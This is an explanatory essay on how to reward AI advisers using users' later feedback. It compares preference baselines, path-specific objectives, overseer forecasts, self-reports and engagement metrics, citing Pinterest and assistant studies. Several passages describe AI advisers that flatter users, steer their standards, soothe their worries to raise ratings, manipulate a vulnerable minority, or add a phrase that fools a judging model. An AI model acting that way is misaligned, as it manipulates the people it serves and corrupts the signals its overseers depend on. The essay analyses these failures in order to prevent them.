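Unlike a path-specific objective, the penalty gives the system an incentive to keep users as they were, because it rewards the system when users go on choosing what their former selves would have liked. Carroll and colleagues say they don't want a system that actively tries to keep preferences from changing, and they combine several measures partly to avoid this.

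### Whose preferences should count

Every baseline is an answer to the question of which version of a person should judge the result. The eight answers that Carroll and colleagues compared in their 2024 paper on changing reward functions go wrong in different ways:

| Answer | Who judges | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person as they are at each moment | The system changes people whenever their later approval outweighs their first dislike |
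| Final | The person as they are at the end | Any change that produces a more generous judge pays |
| Initial | The person as they were at the start | The system entrenches old preferences, or serves them at the later person's expense |
| Natural shifts | The person they would have become without the system | The system gets no credit for helping them do better than that, and can still influence them badly |
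| Constrained real-time | The person at each moment, if the system leaves their development unchanged | Often only inaction qualifies |
| Myopic | The person now, looking one step ahead | Quick influence still pays, and the system is less capable |
| Privileged | One version that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| Unambiguous benefit | Every version the person could become | One objecting version can rule out everything except inaction |

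A 30-day questionnaire comes closest to using the user's final answer, as does ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback. The intuition behind using the final answer is that people judge best in hindsight, but that holds only if the system hasn't changed the person judging.

A path-specific objective with a frozen state corresponds to the initial answer, since it scores the system by the user's original wishes. Such a system can still change the user, as the paper shows with a counterexample adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. A system that serves his original ambition will encourage him to write, which changes him into someone who is miserable writing, and will then keep encouraging him. The system is rewarded for serving the original ambition, and the change in Derek is an unrewarded side effect.

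A policy baseline corresponds to natural shifts, the category in which Carroll and colleagues place the work on path-specific objectives. Derek's case is a counterexample to this answer too, because without the system he would have kept his ambition.

Shortening the horizon doesn't fully solve the problem either. The paper proves that if one irreversible change in a person would let a system earn a higher average reward from then on, a long enough horizon makes the change worthwhile under the real-time answer. This is a reason to prefer short horizons. But clickbait earns reward immediately and loses the user's trust later, so it looks like a bad strategy only over a longer horizon. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for that reason.

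The last answer in the table, the researchers' own proposal, permits influence only if every version of the person that the system could bring about would do at least as well as if the system did nothing. This protects people thoroughly, but it also gives a veto to versions that most of us would want to overrule.

### When changing the user is the benefit

Carroll and colleagues describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her sofa. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want the nudge, but after exercising she is glad of it and wants to be nudged in future, even when she is tired. Her case is mathematically the same as that of Bob and his conspiracy theories, but many people would want the system to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone. No formula based only on the preferences and rewards can give the answer they want in both cases.

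Teaching is the easiest case for a path-specific objective. A pupil's knowledge of algebra isn't delicate, because designers can say which direction is better and an exam can measure it. A pupil's interest in algebra is harder to classify. Suppose drills raise exam results by 10 points, while projects raise them by 6 directly and by another 8 because pupils who come to enjoy algebra practise more. Ordinary outcome reward favours projects by 14 to 10. If the designer marks interest as delicate, the reward favours drills by 10 to 6. The tutor may still inspire pupils, but training doesn't reward it for doing so.

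In therapy the loss is greater. Suppose a client believes his friends despise him, and treatment would help mainly by changing this belief. If the belief is delicate, a therapy chatbot gets credit only for improvements that don't pass through it, such as better sleep from a regular bedtime, so it will learn to give sleep tips. Using a good human therapist as the default policy doesn't fix this. The score would then be based on the beliefs the human therapist would have produced, and the chatbot would still get no credit for changing the client's beliefs itself.

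Quitting smoking shows both kinds of failure at once. Suppose a smoker who wants to quit rates the month from 1 to 5, and the operator calculates a second score with the smoker's cravings and worries held at their starting level:

| What happens | Actual rating | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|
| The adviser does nothing and the user smokes, with some guilt | 3 | 3 |
| The user quits and the craving fades | 5 | 2 |
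| The user smokes and the adviser talks them out of worrying | 5 | 3 |

The ratings are invented, but the pattern is plausible. The path-specific score counts quitting as a month of unrelieved craving, so training favours leaving the smoker alone. A user who has quit and one who has stopped caring can give the same actual rating. In a similar example from the 2024 paper, Alice asks an assistant to help her eat well, and the assistant learns that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more.

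A delicate state has to be subtle, and a craving isn't subtle when the user has asked to lose it, because they have already said which direction is better. The operator can therefore take the craving off the list of delicate states and reward the adviser for a smoke-free month, confirmed by a breath test. The user's wish to quit stays on the list, so the adviser can't gain by talking them into an easier goal, such as cutting down. This works for goals that someone can check and that the user states before the adviser gets involved. It helps less with a therapy client who doesn't yet know what needs to change.

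### Telling good influence from bad

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) reject the aim of removing influence. They argue that systems people use every day will inevitably shape what those people want, and that this is sometimes welcome. Public health already treats the desire to smoke as a legitimate target, because addiction, misinformation and people's surroundings help produce it. Kanwal and Tran also object that Carroll and colleagues' requirement of unambiguous benefit would often mean that a system should do nothing.

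They would instead let a system pursue the user's well-being within limits on how it changes the user. They divide preferences into layers, from momentary wants through goals and identity to values. One limit caps the total conflict between layers over time, and another caps how much the user regrets, at the end, how events went.

These two limits work badly in the smoker's case. An adviser who talks the user out of worrying removes the conflict between wanting a cigarette and wanting to be healthy, and the contented smoker has no regrets. An adviser who helps the user quit causes weeks of conflict first. Kanwal and Tran also want people's values to stay grounded in accurate beliefs, which would rule out the false reassurance. In this case, honesty about the facts seems to matter more than the two limits. Their proposal is a mathematical sketch, so we don't yet know how the limits would behave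 together in training.

Another approach looks at how the person came to decide. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) argues that apparent consent is poor evidence, since someone under coercion may state a decision firmly and someone who has gradually handed over their judgment may be satisfied. It recommends checking whether the person had real alternatives, had their own reasons, and could have disagreed. By this test, the influence on a smoker who asked for help, heard the evidence and could stop the programme at any time was legitimate, however large the change. Alice's assistant fails the test because it soothed her to raise its own score and she had no way of knowing.

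This test is hard to turn into a reward. An operator would probably use a language model to judge the conversations, and its judgments may depend on phrasing. Sharma and colleagues found cases in which their own classifier rated two replies with identical advice differently only because one added a phrase such as "but you know best". If an operator trained on such ratings, the adviser could learn to add the phrase and keep steering the user.

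### Trying it with a language model

The path-specific experiments used a simulated recommender, whose networks had one layer of 100 units, and a toy problem with three actions. The 2026 work is closer to language models. *Deflecting the Value Compass* measures their influence on people, and Kanwal and Tran propose limits on that influence, but neither trains a language model with a path-specific objective.

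An operator could build a rough version by adding a step to hindsight simulation. After the world model predicts the month, a second copy of the simulated user, who has read only the specification sheet that a default adviser would have sent, rates it. The user's purchase is therefore based on the real advice but rated by the standards the user would have had after the default advice. This requires an extra simulation for every chat, and its accuracy is limited by how well the simulator predicts the way advice changes people.

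Separating the variables may be harder than running the simulation. In the ice-cream problem, the person's position is already a separate variable. In a conversation, a sentence such as "Laptops this thin run hot" gives the user true information that should affect the purchase, but it also lowers their expectations for the month. Farquhar and colleagues list this among the method's open problems, since it is often unclear how to divide the real world into variables, and people's beliefs are hard to observe even after someone has decided which ones to protect.

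## Choosing a feedback scheme and testing it

How an operator should train an adviser depends mostly on what the adviser can influence that affects its score, and on how well someone else can predict the results of its advice. The operator can investigate both before training starts, and doesn't have to settle which of a user's beliefs deserve protection before choosing a training method.

### What can change the score

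The operator begins by listing everything that can change the score, working backwards from it, and marks what the adviser can influence. For each marked item, the operator then asks whether a change there would help the user or only raise the score. Here is the list for a laptop adviser that earns the user's 30-day rating:

| What can change the rating | Can the adviser influence it? | Would that help the user? |
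|---|---|---|
| The user's budget | No | |
| Which laptop the user buys | Yes | Yes, if it suits the work |
| What the user expects of a laptop | Yes | Only if the expectation is accurate |
| How the user remembers the month | Yes, especially if they chat again | Rarely |
| Whether the user answers | Yes | No |

Reward hacking can start wherever the adviser has influence that wouldn't help the user. The list should also include choices that people make outside the training code, such as which version of the adviser to launch. The list has to be redone for each new scheme. For example, if a technician's forecast replaces the questionnaire, the last two rows are no longer needed, but the technician's impression of the adviser's message has to be added.

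### What an overseer's forecasts are worth

To test how well an overseer can predict results, the operator has the adviser write two recommendations for each of several hundred users. The overseer predicts which will work out better, and each user receives one of the two at random. A month later, the operator compares users who got the overseer's favourite with users who got the other draft, using results that don't depend on anyone's opinion. If 70% of the first group and 55% of the second finish their films, choosing the overseer's favourite over the other draft raises the completion rate by 15 percentage points. If both groups do equally well, the overseer's predictions are probably of little use for training.

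This test can overstate the overseer's skill if both drafts are conventional, because the overseer may be much worse at ranking ideas they haven't seen before. The operator should therefore include some unusual drafts, after checking that none could do serious harm.

### Four pieces of advice

Suppose a user with an old laptop wants to finish a film. The adviser could flatter them by praising the slim laptop they already like, or give sound advice and recommend the heavy one. It could also suggest keeping the old laptop, editing small copies of the footage, and using the full-size files for the final export, which is unfamiliar to the user but better. Or it could steer the user's standards by persuading them over several chats that short clips are more fun than films.

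The following figures are invented, on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Advice | Real benefit | Immediate rating | Later self-report | Overseer's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | 2 | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| Sound | 6 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Unfamiliar but better | 9 | 4 | 8 | 3 |
| Steering the user's standards | 1 | 6 | 10 | 2 |

Training on immediate ratings selects flattery, which has a benefit of 2. Training on later self-reports selects steering, which has a benefit of 1. The overseer knows laptops but has never edited films this way, so training on their forecasts selects the sound advice, which has a benefit of 6. To select the unfamiliar advice, which has a benefit of 9, the operator needs a record that the adviser can influence only by helping. For example, the operator could take the film that the user described before the first chat and check on day 30 how much of it exists.

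Self-reports do worst here only because training finds the steering. If training misses it, the highest self-report is the 8 for the unfamiliar advice, and the benefit is 9. Let p be the chance that training finds the steering. The average benefit from training on self-reports is then:

9(1 − p) + 1p = 9 − 8p

The overseer's forecasts give 6, so self-reports do better on average only if p is below 3/8, or 37.5%.

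A better overseer lowers that threshold. If A is the average benefit of the advice that the forecasts select, self-reports win when p is below (9 − A)/8:

| What the overseer's forecasts select | Average benefit, A | Self-reports win if p is below |
|---|---|---|
| Always flattery | 2 | 87.5% |
| Flattery half the time, sound advice half the time | 4 | 62.5% |
| Always sound advice | 6 | 37.5% |
| Sound advice half the time, unfamiliar advice half the time | 7.5 | 18.75% |
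| Always the unfamiliar advice | 9 | 0% (never) |

Better forecasts don't always lead to better advice. Suppose the overseer studies film editing and each forecast moves halfway toward the advice's real benefit. The sound advice now scores 6.5 and the unfamiliar advice 6, so training still selects the sound advice. The unfamiliar advice scores higher only when the forecasts have moved more than four-sevenths (about 57%) of the way. The two-draft test therefore measures which advice the overseer prefers, not the average forecast error.

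Nobody knows p in advance, and it probably rises with longer training, a more capable model and more contact with users. Even at the break-even point of 37.5%, self-reports are riskier, because they give either 9 or 1 while the overseer's forecasts reliably give 6. An operator who can't accept an outcome of 1 should choose self-reports only if p is much lower than that.

The average benefit can also hide harm to a few people. In the simulated conversations described earlier, a language model learned to manipulate the 2% of users who rewarded manipulation and to treat the rest properly. If an adviser steered 2% of its users and gave the rest the unfamiliar advice, the average benefit would still look excellent, at 8.84.

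Combining the two signals can help, depending on how the operator does it. Adding the self-report to the forecast gives 13 for sound advice, 12 for steering, 11 for the unfamiliar advice and 7 for flattery, so the sum does no better than the forecast alone. But if the operator discards any advice with a forecast below 3 and ranks the rest by self-report, the unfamiliar advice comes first. It survives the cutoff by only a single point, though, and an adviser trained with such a cutoff may learn to word its steering so that the steering passes.

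### An order for considering the schemes

The comparison suggests looking for trustworthy outcomes first and falling back on judgments only where there are none:

1. Look for a record that the adviser can improve only by helping the user. If one exists and covers most of the benefit, reward that record and keep a different one for testing.
2. If there is no such record, but the overseer did well in the two-draft test, train on the overseer's forecasts. Credit each step only with its own forecast.
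3. If the overseer forecasts badly but could judge a finished month, have a model simulate the month without reading the adviser's messages, and reward the simulated result.
4. If only users can tell whether the advice helped, collect their reports but use them at first only to evaluate the adviser. Consider training on them if the adviser has no contact with users before the questionnaire and the operator has recorded each user's standards beforehand.

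The operator can add other protections to these schemes. If the adviser's last action might inflate every rating equally, it helps to rate a separately drawn action. Scoring the user's tastes at a baseline is useful when nobody can say which tastes are better, but it works poorly for therapy.

For advice on leaving a job or a marriage, many operators will get as far as the fourth item and should probably use later reports only for evaluation. They can train on conduct that experts can judge within a conversation, then check the later reports to see whether that conduct helps people.

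### Testing the trained adviser

An independent record, such as export times, is the most direct check on whether higher scores mean more benefit. It doesn't cover everything that matters, such as whether the user enjoys the work. It can also mislead if the adviser talks the user into an easier project, though recording the user's project before the first chat helps with this. Users who agree to share records may also differ from those who refuse.

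#### Follow-up by someone else

A person or company that the adviser never contacts can ask users how things went. This stops the adviser from choosing when to ask or writing the questions, and users may speak more freely to an outsider. But an outsider can't undo earlier persuasion. If the adviser has convinced a user that all laptops run hot, the user will sincerely repeat that to the outsider.

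The questions users are asked also matter. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Of those who spent 20 minutes discussing a personal matter with GPT-4o, 75% later reported following its advice. The share was still 60% for severe personal problems and high-stakes recommendations. But the advice did not improve these participants' well-being. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the researchers asked about well-being straight after the conversation and again two weeks later. An operator who asked only whether users had taken the advice would have counted the conversations as a success.

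#### Comparison groups

A good month doesn't show that the adviser helped, because the user might have had one anyway. As with withheld advice, the test should randomly assign users to get either the adviser's recommendation or something else. In the five-day study by Akbulut and colleagues, the group without personalization served as the comparison. Without that group, the researchers could easily have mistaken an effect of repeated use for an effect of personalization.

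A comparison can also reveal harms that ratings of the advice would miss. For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to stop using AI assistants for two weeks or, in the control group, for one day. Most used ChatGPT mainly for productivity. Loneliness fell by about 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, and those participants saw more people in person. Some described asking family or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI.

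Loneliness fell more among people who had held their accounts for longer, who would count as the greatest successes under a retention measure. Still, the effect was small, and the researchers found no significant change in emotional state or broader well-being. They measured how long people worked but not how good the work was, so the study doesn't show that ChatGPT left its users worse off overall.

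The trial also shows how uneven dropout could bias a comparison. About 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey of the intervention, compared with 74% of the control group. This may be because the two-week group stood to receive a compliance bonus of $80, while the control group's was $5.71. If lonelier people were more likely to drop out of one group, the comparison would be biased. The researchers got similar estimates after reweighting the data to account for dropout, but reweighting can correct only for differences they had measured. An operator testing an adviser would have the same problem if the adviser drove unhappy users away.

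#### Gaps between reports and records

The same trial shows that people's reports of their AI use can differ from their recorded use. Two weeks after the experiment, the two-week group reported spending 0.43 standard deviations less time on AI than the control group did. Among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT usage data, Zhao and colleagues found no significant difference in time spent or messages sent.

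The gap is only suggestive, because the logs covered only ChatGPT and came from fewer people, and the logged differences pointed in the same direction as the reports. Participants who had just been paid to give up AI may also have wanted to say they had cut down. Nobody had trained ChatGPT to influence these answers, so an operator who finds a gap between ratings and export times can't assume the adviser caused it.

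The operator should instead check whether the gap between users' reports and the records grew during outcome training, and whether it is larger among users randomly assigned extra chats with the adviser. These checks miss any steering that changes the report and the record together. For example, if an adviser persuades users to make only short clips, they report a good month and their export times improve, so no gap appears.

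#### Retraining with a shorter horizon

The two-copy comparison suggested for MONA can also show whether an unwanted habit comes from passing credit between chats. If only the copy trained with that credit uses January's chat to prepare users for March's questionnaire, the credit is the likely cause. If both copies do it, possible explanations are that the habit earns reward within a single chat, that a later chat takes place before the earlier one is rated, or that the company is selecting among versions over a longer period.

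Retraining only a small or half-trained copy to save money can make a feedback scheme look safer than it is. In the simulated news recommender built by Krueger and colleagues, selecting among learners led to larger changes in users only when the recommenders' accuracy was above about 60%. At low accuracy, the selected recommenders changed their users less than ordinary ones did, so an operator who compared only those would have concluded that selection was harmless.

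When an agent in a complicated setting fails to exploit an opportunity, it may have lacked either the incentive or the ability. Krueger and colleagues designed their prisoner's dilemma partly to avoid this ambiguity, since almost any learner can find the exploit in a tiny problem if training rewards it. An operator can run its own training code on such a problem, including whatever selects among versions. If the small agent learns to sacrifice reward now for more later, the training is less short-sighted than the discount factor suggests. Passing this test is weaker evidence about the full system, because context swapping worked on the small problems but not in the recommender.

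All these tests lose value if the operator trains on them or keeps relaunching variants until one passes. The operator is then selecting the adviser partly by its test results, and needs a new measure to test it.

### Pinterest's rewards for later engagement

The most detailed recent account of a large company rewarding a system for users' later behaviour is *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026). It describes a system at Pinterest, which recommends images rather than giving advice. Whether someone comes back next month is a sparse and late signal, so the team looked for behaviour within a visit that predicts it.

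The researchers studied people who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks, and looked for behavior that predicted being active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. About 4% of these people became that active. Saving images and exploring related ones predicted the change. Clicking also predicted it before the researchers adjusted for how many images people had seen, but after the adjustment, more clicking predicted less later activity. An apparent sign of satisfaction can therefore mostly reflect how much the system showed people.

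The team then added three rewards to the system that ranks images on the home page. One credits an image with later saves, downloads and screenshots in the same visit. Another penalizes images that people open and abandon almost at once. The third rewards images that draw people into subjects outside their established interests. Experiments on the home page used 1.5% of traffic for three to four weeks:

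| Reward added | Successful sessions | Total time spent |
|---|---|---|
| Later actions in the visit | +0.36% | +0.10% |
| Penalty for abandoned images | +0.16% | +0.35% |
| New interests | +0.10% | +0.15% |

The number of weekly users also rose by about 0.1% with the first reward. These gains are small but statistically significant, and they are presumably worth having at Pinterest's size.

None of these metrics measures whether users benefit. A session counts as successful if the person saves, searches for, clicks on or just opens something. Wang and colleagues support this measure by showing that it correlates with how often people return, but that is also a measure of use. Someone who finds a kitchen design in two minutes and leaves adds less to total time than someone who scrolls all evening. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that less time in a product is often a sign that it worked, so companies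 could disagree about whether the same figure is a success. The closest thing to evidence of benefit is that people hid and reported fewer images after the team added the penalty.

Pinterest's first version of that penalty treated any image abandoned within a second as a bad recommendation, and the average results on the home page improved. Longer measurement showed that this average was misleading even by Pinterest's own standard, because less regular users were becoming less engaged and returning less. The home page was also taking activity from other parts of the service. The team switched to a limit of half a second for less regular users, and a month-long experiment found improvements for both regular and less regular users.

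The first reward stops counting when the visit ends, but the team chose what to launch from experiments lasting weeks. This outer loop favours anything that brings people back, including changes in their tastes. Wang and colleagues count one such change as a success, a 0.18% rise in the share of weekly users engaging with two or more kinds of interest. The measure can't distinguish people who discovered something they love from people who picked up another habit.

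### Assistants: use, conduct and well-being

Companies that make assistants also publish measures of use. *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, a Reuters story published in The Straits Times in October 2026, covers OpenAI's first report on teenage users. In nearly half of the conversations where a reminder to take a break appeared, the teenager took one or ended the chat within five minutes. Many conversations end within five minutes anyway, so this figure means little without a comparison to similar conversations that had no reminder. It also doesn't show whether the teenagers were better off.

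According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which draws on the Wall Street Journal, OpenAI tests whether a model asks the right questions in conversations about mental health, recognizes urgency and encourages people to seek human help. More than 80 licensed experts helped shape the test. It is close to an overseer's forecast, because the experts decide beforehand which conduct is likely to help. It doesn't measure whether people keep using the model or benefit from it, and its value depends on whether the experts are right.

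Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) go further in *Long-term Measurements*, a position paper from August. They want developers to track loneliness, dependence, skills and well-being over months and use the results in training, as limits or as reward. Three of the five researchers give Google addresses, and the other two Cornell and Stanford. Their case for long records is convincing, because ten mentions of depressive thoughts in one conversation may reflect curiosity, while one mention a week for ten weeks may mean that someone is getting worse.

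Data on how an assistant affects people over time can come from randomized trials, field studies, or simulated users. Randomized trials can establish causes, but people drop out, behave differently when they know someone is watching, and usually take part for only a few weeks. Field studies capture ordinary use but can't separate the assistant's effect from everything else in a person's life, and companies hold most of the data. Simulated users are safe and cheap, but they become unrealistic over long periods and can't reveal harms that are absent from their training data.

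This proposal does aim to benefit users, but the assistant could influence the score it is trained on. Mitchell and colleagues suggest estimating a person's psychological state from what they write to the assistant, since questionnaires don't scale. If the assistant responds to sadness by changing the subject, users may mention sadness less, and their estimated well-being will rise. The researchers warn that not mentioning a symptom doesn't mean a person doesn't have it, and that such estimates are only weak approximations unless properly validated. That is a good reason to use these estimates for monitoring instead of training, and to validate them against interviews by people who have no contact with the assistant.

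Anderson and colleagues, who argue for optimizing models for well-being, are more cautious about the order of steps. They would send opt-in questionnaires days or weeks after a conversation, use them first for evaluation, and train on them only where researchers have validated them. For broad studies, they suggest established measures such as the Satisfaction with Life Scale and measures specific to the decision at hand. They accept that follow-ups can be biased, sparse and intrusive, but reply that companies already optimize for engagement, which also shapes people's lives, and that nobody audits this.

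Feedback schemes can use three kinds of training signal, listed here from cheapest to most expensive. The first scores each reply for conduct that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping someone tolerate uncertainty about a relationship instead of reassuring them too early. The second rewards progress during a conversation, using a model trained to predict the conversation's eventual outcome. The third is based on actual outcomes and favors whole conversations that end in less regret.

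Only the first kind avoids learning from later reports, provided that researchers validate the conduct once and don't revise it afterwards. For the second kind, Anderson and colleagues suggest adding the intermediate rewards in a way that is known to leave the best strategy unchanged. This makes learning faster without introducing new exploits, but it preserves any exploit already in the final measure. If steering earns the highest report, as in the four-option comparison, it remains the best strategy, and the intermediate rewards may help training find it sooner. Validating a regret questionnaire beforehand doesn't rule this out, because the validation participants had not spent a month with an adviser trained to lower their regret.
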